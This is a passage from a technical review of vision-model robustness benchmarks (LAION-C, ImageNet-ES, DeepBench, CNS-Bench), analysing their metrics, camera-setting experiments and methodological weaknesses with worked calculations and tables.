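The shortfall is partly arithmetic, because $\kappa$ cannot be high when the two accuracies differ, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best model had an accuracy of 98.6% and the average person 53.1%. Even if the model failed only on images that people also got wrong, $\kappa$ would be 0.03. Over all six distortions, the accuracies of EVA and the average person limit $\kappa$ to about 0.60, so a value of 0.4 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

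The experiment also cannot show how consistent people are with one another on LAION-C, because each image received only one human response. Klein and colleagues, who include two of the LAION-C researchers, also note that the benchmark's consistency values were reported without confidence intervals. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, because with 400 the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed an older comparison of 52 models, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with models, but the intervals of models next to each other in the ranking all overlapped.

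### Artificial distortions and real cameras

LAION-C's Mosaic distortion replaces parts of a scene with tiny photographs, which no ordinary camera does, so a low Mosaic score does not show that a model will fail in fog or with a cheap sensor. If a developer weighted each test by how often its conditions occur, as Drenkow and colleagues suggest, most of LAION-C would get almost no weight.

Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial but consider this necessary for novelty, since web-scale training data probably already includes every realistic corruption. They present LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected inputs, and the paper's summary for general readers likewise describes the aim as reliability in situations not covered in training.

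The argument is reasonable for comparing general-purpose models, but it assumes that robustness to one unfamiliar distortion carries over to others. The resemblance experiments by Mintun and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because gains were largest on corruptions similar to the training augmentations. Li and colleagues also did not check whether LAION-C scores predict accuracy on real degraded photographs. Stickers and Geometric Shapes have a clearer practical use as rough tests of how well models recognize partly hidden objects.

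Models rank fairly similarly on LAION-C and ImageNet-C despite the difference in difficulty. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs came out in the same order on both. Li and colleagues report that LAION-C separates models better, with a standard deviation of about 27% across nine LAION-trained models, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks. The 27% probably includes variation between distortion types or strengths, because the overall scores they list for four such models range only from 36.4% to 57.3%.

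Developers of newer models still report results on the older benchmark, ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to Meta's DINOv2, claims the best robustness on it among the models compared. If a model's training set came from the web, such a result should be treated with caution, because the model may have seen similar distortions in training. The general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

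*Back to Source* (2026) reuses the distortions to study models that keep adapting to the images they receive in use. It draws the small pictures for Mosaic and Stickers from 5,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the full 50,000, so scores on its images may not be directly comparable with scores on the original LAION-C images. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. But the images are public, so a future dataset collected from the web could include them, which would weaken the benchmark in the same way as ImageNet-C.

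## ImageNet-ES: photographs retaken under different camera settings

ImageNet-C and LAION-C use software to distort finished images. Developers care about photographs that came out dark, blurred or noisy in the camera. The first large studies of whether a classifier's performance on software-distorted images predicts its performance on such photographs seemed to disagree.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

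In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a distribution shift synthetic if someone modified the test images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a test set that their co-author Benjamin Recht and others had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

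As with mCE, a model can score well on ImageNetV2 merely because it is more accurate in general. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ through the results of 78 models trained without any special robustness method. For any accuracy on the standard test set, the curve gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

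$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on the new set, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 67% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 points. A worse model can do better on this measure, as it can on relative corruption error. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

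Effective robustness to simulated corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Training on much larger data sets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and others ran a narrower check, limited to blur. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Here, methods that reduced errors on simulated blur did also reduce errors on the real blurry photographs.

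Both findings can be right because the two test sets differ from ImageNet in different ways. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs that nobody selected for blur or noise, so coping well with blur gives a network little advantage. The Flickr photographs have the same kind of fault as the simulated images. This fits the evidence from Mintun and colleagues that robustness carries over mainly between similar distortions. The results of Taori and colleagues are also compatible with this explanation, since their correlation uses an average over many corruptions. They note that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors on natural shifts between data sets. Even so, models trained with those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on these shifts.

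The Flickr test has no sharp versions of the same scenes, so researchers cannot separate the effect of blur from that of other differences, such as unusual subjects. A cleaner experiment is to photograph the same picture many times, changing only the camera settings and the light.

### A camera in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) retook 2,000 photographs from TinyImageNet, which covers 200 of ImageNet's classes, under different camera settings. They lined a small room with blackout fabric and showed each photograph at its original resolution on a 55-inch television. A Canon EOS RP camera stood one metre from the screen, and a computer controlled the camera and two ceiling lamps.

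The resulting data set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Half of the 2,000 original photographs are for testing. Each was retaken with the lamps on and with them off. Under each lighting condition, the camera used 27 manual settings, combining three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and took five more shots with automatic exposure, which gives 64,000 test images. The other half, meant for training and tuning, uses 64 manual settings.

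Raising the ISO, the camera's amplification, brightens both the picture and its noise without collecting more light. A slower shutter collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (a smaller f-number) also collects more light but blurs objects nearer or farther than the point of focus. Both kinds of blur should hardly occur in ImageNet-ES, because a stationary camera photographed still pictures on a flat screen. The settings therefore mostly change exposure and noise.

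Exposure, here meaning the brightness of the recorded picture, can be compared across settings with one formula. If $S$ is the ISO value, $t$ the shutter time in seconds and $N$ the f-number, then before clipping

$$\text{exposure}\ \propto\ \frac{S\,t}{N^2}$$

For ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16, this gives $250\cdot0.25/256=0.244$. For ISO 16,000, 1/1000 second and f/9, it gives $16{,}000\cdot0.001/81=0.198$, so the two pictures are about equally bright. Baek and colleagues list the accuracy for all 27 settings. The table shows ten of them for ResNet-50, with exposure calculated relative to ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16. ResNet-50's accuracy on the original photographs is 86.3%.

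| ISO | Shutter (s) | Aperture | Relative exposure | Accuracy, lamps on (%) | Accuracy, lamps off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/16 | 0.004 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/5 | 0.04 | 57.9 | 50.5 |
| 250 | 1/60 | f/9 | 0.21 | 78.1 | 76.7 |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 | f/16 | 0.26 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 | f/9 | 0.81 | 79.3 | 76.9 |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/16 | 1 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| 16,000 | 1/60 | f/16 | 4.3 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
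| 250 | 1/4 | f/5 | 10 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| 16,000 | 1/60 | f/5 | 44 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| 16,000 | 1/4 | f/5 | 655 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Exposure explains most of the differences. Accuracy is close to its maximum over a fairly wide range and falls steeply on both sides.

Noise has surprisingly little effect on accuracy. At ISO 16,000, 1/1000 second and f/9, the sensor collects 79 times less light than at ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16, so photon noise is about nine times as large relative to the signal. Accuracy with the lamps on is still the same, probably because the camera takes 26-megapixel pictures and shrinking them for the network averages out much of the noise. Noise does more harm in dark pictures. The third and fourth rows have similar exposures, but the pictures at ISO 16,000 received 53 times less light, and accuracy on them is 5 to 8 points lower.

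The lamps affected accuracy like a small increase in exposure. Averaged over all 27 camera settings, accuracy was 50.2% with or without the lamps. But the lamps raised accuracy at all 12 settings darker than ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16, and lowered it at 13 of the 14 brighter settings.

### Automatic exposure

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 labeled only 32.2% of the pictures correctly, which is worse than its average over the manual settings, even though those include some that no photographer would use. All eleven models that Baek and colleagues tested scored 10 to 48 points higher at their best manual setting than with automatic exposure. They conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than image classification.

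A simpler explanation, at least for this data set, is that the camera probably overexposed the pictures heavily. With the lamps on, each of the eleven models had an accuracy under automatic exposure that fell between its accuracies at the same two manual settings, with relative exposures of about 13 and 25. The camera based its exposure on the whole frame, and most automatic systems brighten a frame that is largely black. A bright picture in a blacked-out room is an unusually hard case for such a system, so the result is weak evidence about automatic exposure in an evenly lit room.

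Baek and colleagues also compare the benefit of good settings with that of larger models. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, reached 83.8% accuracy at its best setting, while OpenCLIP-h, with about 120 times as many parameters, reached 79.1% with automatic exposure. OpenCLIP-h also gained from better settings, scoring 94.7% at its best one, the same as on the original photographs.

### What digital augmentation repaired

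Baek and colleagues tested whether digital augmentation prepares a network for these pictures by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on the originals of the 1,000 photographs set aside for training. In some runs, they replaced half of the training images with rephotographed ones, leaving out the most distorted. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the ImageNet-ES column covers all manual settings.

| Training images | Original photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
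|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped and mirrored | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half rephotographed, no colour changes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half rephotographed, with all digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by about 6 points and slightly lowered the score on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on rephotographed images added 6 points on ImageNet-ES and less than one on ImageNet-C. A developer choosing between these networks by ImageNet-C score would have picked the one that performed worse with this camera.

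This is partly because overexposure destroys information. Suppose two neighbouring areas have brightness 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four times the exposure they would be 1.2 and 2.4, so the camera records both as 1 and the edge between them disappears. No training method can recover that edge, although a network can learn to rely on the detail that remains elsewhere in the picture.

The experiment is still a weak test of augmentation, because 1,000 photographs are very few. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained at full scale with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% over the manual settings, 11 points more than the standard version. Baek and colleagues list the augmented model as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may account for some of the difference. Training on the rephotographed images also had an advantage, because they came from the same camera, screen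 and room as the test images.

### Printed pictures under six kinds of light

The ceiling lamps could change the television's pictures only a little because a television emits its own light, while most objects only reflect it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test photographs on A4 sheets of PVC, chosen partly because it reflects little glare. They fixed each sheet to a board 28 centimetres from the same camera and used two lamps to create six kinds of lighting that differed in strength and direction. Under each kind of lighting, they photographed every sheet with the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, producing a set of 192,000 images called ImageNet-ES Diverse.

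ResNet-50's average accuracy over the manual settings fell from about 50% on the screen to 12% on the prints. Fast shutter speeds that had worked for the bright screen gave poor pictures of the prints. Automatic exposure reached 17.6%, which this time was better than the manual average but still far below the best fixed setting.

### Choosing the setting by the classifier's confidence

The best exposure for a screen is thus wrong for a print. Baek and colleagues' answer is Lens, a method that takes several photographs of a scene at different settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. If $x_p$ is the photograph at setting $p$ and $\hat p_c(x_p)$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, Lens selects

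$$p^*=\arg\max_{p}\ \max_{c}\ \hat p_c(x_p)$$

Lens needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. The earlier ImageNet-ES experiments supported its use of confidence, which had followed accuracy across camera settings more closely than newer scores designed to detect unfamiliar images. Some of those newer scores rated badly exposed photographs as normal.

The next table gives the average accuracy of twelve models, in percent. On the original photographs, their average is 90.7%.

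| How the setting is chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Best single setting for both sets together | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens, all 27 settings | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Correct if any of the 27 photographs is | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens clearly beats automatic exposure. Its lead over a fixed setting on ImageNet-ES is less convincing, because the fixed setting is a compromise between a bright screen and dim prints. On the screen alone, a fixed setting of ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16 gives ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 79.7%, against 78.6% for Lens, and it also beats Lens for the other ten models with published results for each setting. Lens is therefore most useful for a camera that photographs very different scenes. For a camera fixed above a conveyor belt in steady light, a developer could try a few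 dozen settings once and keep the best.

The last row of the table is too high to use as a target because it allows 27 attempts per scene, some of which succeed by luck. For ResNet-50 on the screen, it gives 92.4%, which is higher than the network's 86.0% on the original photographs.

Taking 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, which is too long for many uses. Baek and colleagues tested smaller sets of camera settings with a version of EfficientNet-B0 fine-tuned for the 200 classes. The 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds take only 0.16 seconds, and accuracy with them on the screen was 78.6%, slightly higher than with all 27. On the prints, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, because dim scenes need slow shutter speeds.

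Baek and colleagues name overconfidence as the main weakness of Lens. Suppose a classifier labels three photographs of a toucan as "toucan" with confidence 0.55, "toucan" with 0.80 and "pelican" with 0.90. Lens keeps the third because its confidence is highest, and gets the label wrong although the other two were right.

### Voting over several photographs

A follow-up from the same university, first released in December 2025, addresses this problem. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, keep five photographs instead of one and choose them by how normal they look to the network's early layers. For each photograph $i$, the program computes the mean $\mu_{i,l}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{i,l}$ of the features in layer $l$ and compares them with the same statistics for ordinary ImageNet photographs, marked $s$:

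$$S_i=-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\|^2+\|\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\|^2\Big)$$

The score is highest, at zero, when the statistics are identical. The program uses the first three layers and keeps the five photographs with the highest scores. It makes 64 versions of each by cropping and mirroring, keeps the 3% of all versions with the most certain predictions, and chooses the label by a vote among those nine or so predictions.

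With a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet, the method reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on the prints. The best combinations of Lens with existing ways of adapting CLIP reached 84.9% and 65.2%. With only automatic exposures, the same adaptation methods reached at most 58.2% and 41.7%. Adding digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to those exposures made every method worse on ImageNet-ES and hardly changed the results on the prints, which agrees with the earlier fine-tuning experiment.

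Most of the improvement over Lens comes from the voting. Im and colleagues report the accuracy of several simpler variants:

| Photographs used for the vote | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 86.5 | 61.9 |
| All 27 | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| Five with the highest confidence, as in Lens | 87.0 | 66.8 |
| Five with the highest score $S_i$ | 87.9 | 67.3 |

The new score improves accuracy by less than one point over voting across all 27 photographs or across the five with the most confident predictions. The test has only 1,000 different pictures, so differences this small are uncertain. The reference statistics and the test pictures also both come from ImageNet. In a simpler version of the system, accuracy fell by up to 1.5 points when Im and colleagues took the statistics from LAION images instead.

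The method still has to take more than five photographs of each scene, so a bird would often leave before the last one. Im and colleagues tested it only on static scenes, and they suggest using it for inspection and fixed surveillance cameras.

### Screens and prints as stand-ins for scenes

Both data sets contain real sensor noise and real overexposure, which a program that edits finished files can only imitate. Their scenes, however, are flat pictures, so moving a lamp does not shift the shadows on a photographed toucan as it would on a real one. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen may not reproduce how light interacts with solid objects, and prints solve only part of this problem. Both data sets also lack blur from motion and depth, so neither is enough to determine whether the result for the Flickr photographs holds more widely.

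The pictures have also been photographed twice. The first photograph fixed the exposure and reduced the scene to the range of brightness that an ordinary image file can hold. A real scene with a sunlit window and a dark corner has a much wider range, and there may be no single exposure that suits both. Printing reduces the quality further. The low scores on the prints therefore reflect the effects of ink and plastic as well as light and camera settings, and there is no perfectly exposed print for comparison.

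All the photographs come from one camera with a large sensor, and Baek and colleagues expect the same settings to give different pictures on other hardware. Noise would probably matter more with a phone's smaller sensor.

The averages over all settings also depend on which settings the researchers included. Seven of the 27 are at least 20 times brighter or at least 100 times darker than ISO 250, ¼ second and f/16, and a real camera would rarely use them for such a screen. As with the severities of ImageNet-C, a developer should look at the results for the exposures that their own camera produces.

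## DeepBench: perturbations chosen by a language model for six domains

Images from an X-ray department are very different from images from a delivery van, so a developer has to decide which perturbations are worth testing. DeepBench, an open-source framework, uses a language model to make that choice. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann et al., 2025) presents it as a tool for people who use large pretrained models without knowing what images the models were trained on, and who may have no labeled images of their own.

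### From a description to a set of perturbations

The user briefly describes the domain, including details such as where the images come from and what they show. DeepBench sends this description to a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a list of 16 perturbations and a one-line explanation of each. The list includes noise, blur, rotations, flips, warps, shadows, rain, clouds, and changes of brightness, contrast and colour. The language model picks from this list and gives a reason for each choice.

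Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated the request ten times for each of six domains and kept the perturbations that won a majority vote. GPT-4o consistently chose changes in brightness and contrast for every domain. It also chose rain, shadows and motion blur for driving, and clouds for satellite images.

DeepBench then applies the chosen perturbations at several strengths and averages the errors. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a perturbation, such as the angle of a rotation or the density of rain. Ideally, each setting would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the domain $\mathcal D$, written $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$. The program approximates this with $K$ settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ drawn from that distribution, and applies each of them to all $m$ test images:

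$$\text{average error}\approx\frac{E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)+\dots+E(\theta_K)}{K}$$

Here $E(\theta_k)$ is the share of the $m$ images that the model mislabels at setting $\theta_k$. When correct labels are unavailable, the program computes the flip probability, which is how often the model's label for the perturbed image differs from its label for the clean image.

The mix of settings can change the average a lot, as can the weights given to different corruptions. For example, a test might count heavy rain as much as light rain even though heavy rain is rare in the domain.

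### Six data sets and three zero-shot models

| Domain | Images | What the model has to name | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound scans from eight collections | Type of image | 126–999 |
| Driving | Objects cropped from street scenes (KITTI) | Car, person, tram or truck | 156–4,660 |
| Manufacturing | Industrial items (MVTec AD) | Type of item, from 15 | 60–391 |
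| People | Small greyscale faces (FER13) | Emotion, from 7 | 751–1,093 |
| Satellite | Aerial pictures from Google Earth (AID) | Type of scene, from 15 | 800 |
| Handheld | Photographs of food (Food-101) | Dish, from 101 | 1,000 |

Because the classes differ so much in size, DeepBench uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

Two of the tasks are easier than their names suggest. In the first domain, labelled "Medical Diagnosis" in the results, the models only have to tell, for example, a hand X-ray from a breast ultrasound scan, so CLIP's clean accuracy of 97% is not evidence that it can detect disease. The "Manufacturing Quality" task uses a collection made for finding defects, but the models only have to identify the item in the picture.

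CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN convert images and text into embeddings in the same space, and choose the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. If a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "car" and 0.25 to "truck", the label is "car". If noise changes these values to 0.22 and 0.24, the label becomes "truck". SigLIP differs from CLIP mainly in its training, which scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch.

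The ALIGN results need caution because they almost certainly come from Kakao Brain's public model, not Google's original. Koddenbrock and colleagues load models from public libraries, and Google released neither its data nor its code. According to Google Research's *ALIGN* (2021), the original was trained on 1.8 billion loosely filtered pairs of images and text, while Kakao Brain's *ALIGN (base model)* was trained on 700 million other pairs. Kakao Brain (2022) lists EfficientNet-B7 as its image network, but Koddenbrock and colleagues describe the larger EfficientNet-L2 used in Google's version.

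### Driving as a worked example

The baseline for all relative measures is CLIP with a large vision transformer, ViT-L/14, so CLIP scores 1 on each of them. These are the results for driving:

| Model | Clean balanced accuracy | mCE | Relative corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ALIGN | 0.86 | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP | 0.80 | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |

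ALIGN is more accurate than CLIP on clean images, makes only 5% more errors on perturbed ones, and changes its labels less often. Yet its relative corruption error is more than ten times CLIP's. To see how these figures fit together, treat all the perturbations as a single one. The clean errors are 14% for ALIGN and 26% for CLIP, and only one pair of errors under perturbation then matches both published ratios, 28.80% for ALIGN and 27.42% for CLIP:

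$$\frac{28.80}{27.42}\approx1.05,\qquad\frac{28.80-14}{27.42-26}=\frac{14.80}{1.42}\approx10.4$$

Perturbation raises ALIGN's balanced error by about 15 percentage points and CLIP's by less than 1.5. ALIGN is more sensitive, but the ratio between the two increases is large mostly because CLIP's is so small. The ratio would be 7.7 if CLIP's increase were half a point larger, and 16.1 if it were half a point smaller. Three more mistakes in the smallest of the four classes, which has 156 images, would change the balanced error by about half a point.

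The published score is even less stable because it averages one ratio per perturbation. If CLIP loses 4 points to rain and 0.2 to shadows while ALIGN loses 16 and 5, the two ratios are 4 and 25, which average 14.5. The ratio of the total losses is 5.

In these results, the two models are about equally good on perturbed images, and ALIGN is better on clean ones. The figure of 10.39 still suggests that ALIGN may lose its lead in bad conditions, but it does not mean that ALIGN makes ten times as many mistakes.

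The same instability affects the paper's overall ranking. CLIP has the lowest mCE in all six domains. Koddenbrock and colleagues call ALIGN the weakest of the three models, and it does have the highest relative corruption error in five domains, including one score of 14.78. By mCE, however, SigLIP is the worst in four domains and ALIGN in only one.

### Testing without labels

ALIGN loses far more accuracy than CLIP on driving images but flips fewer labels. This is possible because not every flip is harmful. Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy, $R$ the share of images whose label changes from right to wrong, $W$ the share that changes from wrong to right, and $O$ the share that changes from one wrong label to another. Then

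$$\text{accuracy under perturbation}=A_0-R+W,\qquad\text{flip probability}=R+W+O$$

The numbers in this example are invented but roughly match the published ratios. Out of 100 images, CLIP might change 20 labels, with 8 going from right to wrong, 7 from wrong to right and 5 from one wrong label to another. Its accuracy would fall by one point. ALIGN might change 18 labels, with 16 going from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, and lose 15 points. A model that starts with more errors has more of them to correct by accident.

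Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption can raise accuracy through unstable corrections of this kind. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model keeps its answer but the answer's probability falls, a change that counting flips does not detect.

Even so, in most of the DeepBench tests, accuracy falls as flip probability rises. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues added two text-generating models, LLaVA and Gemma, in *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, an extended version under review. They found a correlation of about −0.90 between flip probability and accuracy across all combinations of model, domain and perturbation, and they call flip probability a reliable substitute for accuracy when there are no labels.

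That holds better for one use than for another. The next table compares ALIGN with SigLIP on the original results.

| Domain | ALIGN mCE | SigLIP mCE | ALIGN flip rate | SigLIP flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Handheld | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| Manufacturing | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Medical | 2.64 | 3.42 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
| People | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
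| Satellite | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.81 |

In three of the five domains where the errors differ (driving, handheld and people), the model with fewer flips has the higher error, so choosing by flip rate would have picked the worse model. Flips alone cannot show $A_0$, which differs between models but stays the same when one model is tested on different perturbations. A developer without labels can therefore use flips to find which perturbations disrupt a given model, but should label at least a few hundred images before choosing between models.

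### Weak points of the selection

To check GPT-4o's choices, Koddenbrock and colleagues listed perturbations that it should always or never pick for a domain. Rain, for example, belongs in driving but not in medical imaging. GPT-4o's choices were consistent with these lists. However, the lists contain only obvious cases, and agreement with them does not show that the choices match what cameras in the domain produce. The ten repetitions are also weak evidence of stability, because they used the setting that makes a language model's output as repeatable as possible.

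The extended version tested eleven language models, this time with different random seeds. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama broke no rules, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. The published example is a request for augmentations useful in the domain, which is a question about training. GPT-4o's output accordingly included mirrored faces, as a way to "increase dataset diversity". Mirroring may well help in training, but a camera in use rarely produces mirrored pictures. A request for the faults that the camera is likely to produce would be better suited to testing.

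The perturbation strengths have no measured basis either. The formula requires settings drawn from the domain's own distribution, but nobody estimated that distribution from images. Judging strengths by eye would not solve this, since *VLM-RobustBench* found that a perturbation's visual severity only weakly predicts its difficulty. A noise profile of real images from the domain would at least give a realistic range for noise. Koddenbrock and colleagues also did not run one generic set of perturbations on all six domains, so they did not measure the benefit of tailoring perturbations to each domain.

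Finally, the text and tables disagree in places. According to the summary of a comparison of seven CLIP variants, higher input resolution reduces robustness in every domain. The table shows the opposite, with the 336 × 336 pixel variant having a lower mCE (between 0.85 and 0.97) than the standard 224 × 224 one in all six domains.

The baseline, CLIP ViT-L/14, also differs between the two comparisons. Its clean accuracy on driving is 0.74 in the first and 0.69 in the second, and on medical images it is 0.97 and 0.85. The first comparison probably used a variant with a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit in the network applies to its input), because its figures nearly match those that the second comparison lists separately for that variant. The medical errors of 3% and 15% are very different denominators for mCE, so the mCE values in the two tables are not comparable.

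### Generating snow with a diffusion model

DeepBench's list includes rain but not snow or fog, and adding them would only partly help. A program that edits pixels can draw white flecks over a photograph, but it cannot easily add snow to a branch or a car roof, because an image file does not record where those surfaces are. A change of season is even harder to simulate because it alters the leaves, the ground and the light.

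Diffusion models can produce such pictures. These networks start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, until they have produced a new image. Earlier benchmarks used one prompt for the plain object and another for the object in snow. This gives only two conditions, and the object itself may change between them, for example to a different bird in a different pose.

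Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the shift gradual. They trained a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of object and shift. If $\theta$ now stands for the diffusion model's own parameters, the altered model is

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

During training, the adapter learns to make the model respond to the prompt for a toucan as if the prompt also included heavy snow. Afterwards, the scale $s$ controls the amount of snow in the picture, from none at 0 to the most at 2.5, the highest scale in the benchmark. The starting noise stays the same, and the adapter is off for the first quarter of the steps, so the bird mostly keeps its shape and position.

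The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six of the shifts are weather or airborne dust (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. Building it required 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 GPU hours. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 images at six scales and kept 192,168 of them.

### Checking that the label survives

A strong slider can destroy the object, so a classifier that does not answer "toucan" may be right and the picture is no longer a fair test. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated a separate set of pictures with snow and cartoon shifts. They automatically accepted pictures that several classifiers recognised, and 14 graduate students judged the remaining 2,700 or so, two to a picture. Of the 2,966 pictures at each scale, 2,955 still clearly showed their class at scale 0.5,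 but only 2,110 (71%) did at scale 2.5.

They then used these judgements to test an automatic filter with four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with text, one naming only the class and the other naming both the class and the shift. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. The filter discards a picture if at least two checks flag it.

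| Filter | Pictures without the object removed | Good pictures wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text comparison only | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

The second column matters because the good pictures a filter removes tend to be the hard ones, and losing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. In a final check of 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark, people found three that did not show their class. With a sample of that size, the true share of such pictures could be from about 0.2% to 3%.

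The filter may also introduce bias because it partly uses CLIP and DINOv2, which are among the models the benchmark tests. It is more likely to remove pictures that these models handle poorly.

### Results on gradual shifts

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 shifts, and the relative corruption error with AlexNet as the baseline.

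| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 72 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 69 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 93 | 92 | 89 | 79 | 0.69 |
| DeiT3-base | 91 | 90 | 88 | 79 | 0.61 |
| VMamba-base | 91 | 91 | 89 | 80 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 91 | 86 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 0.23 |

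CLIP and DINOv2 lose the least accuracy, but they were also used to help filter the pictures, so part of their lead may come from the filter. DeiT3 uses the same basic design as ViT-B/16 but a newer training recipe, and it is ten points more accurate at the highest scale.

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba, which reads an image as a sequence and updates a running summary of it, is more robust in design than transformers and convolutional networks such as ResNet and ConvNeXt. The evidence is thin because it rests on one VMamba model, which leads DeiT3 by one point at scale 2.5. The ranking also depends on the measure. DeiT3 beats ConvNeXt on relative corruption error, but ConvNeXt does better after a correction for accuracy on unshifted images.

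The sliders also show each picture's failure point, the lowest scale at which a classifier mislabels it. If a classifier recognises a toucan at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. Failures under snow build up gradually as the scale rises, but many failures under the cartoon shift occur around 1.5, perhaps because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures are debatable, since a cartoon toucan could reasonably count as both a toucan and a comic book.

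Model rankings sometimes change with the scale of the shift. Under the painting shift, ViT-B/16 did better than the other designs at low scales and worse at high ones. An average over all scales would hide this change.

### Generated and real weather

The scale does not measure a physical amount of snow or fog. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the generated pictures at scale 1, 49% at scale 1.5 and 84% at scale 2.5. The low figure at scale 1 helps explain why accuracy there is hardly lower than at scale 0.

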